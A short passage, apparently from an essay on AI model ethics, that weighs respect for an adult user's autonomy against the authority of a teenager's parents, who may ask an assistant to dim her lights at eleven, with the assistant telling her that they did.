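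He may then be lonelier than if the assistant had pushed him harder. For an adult who understands the choice, that risk is worth accepting, partly because the assistant could be wrong about him. The teenager's case is different because we already let parents and teachers overrule her about some things for the sake of the adult she will become. The company doesn't have that authority, but her parents do, so the assistant can dim the lights at eleven if they have asked it to, and it should tell her that they did.
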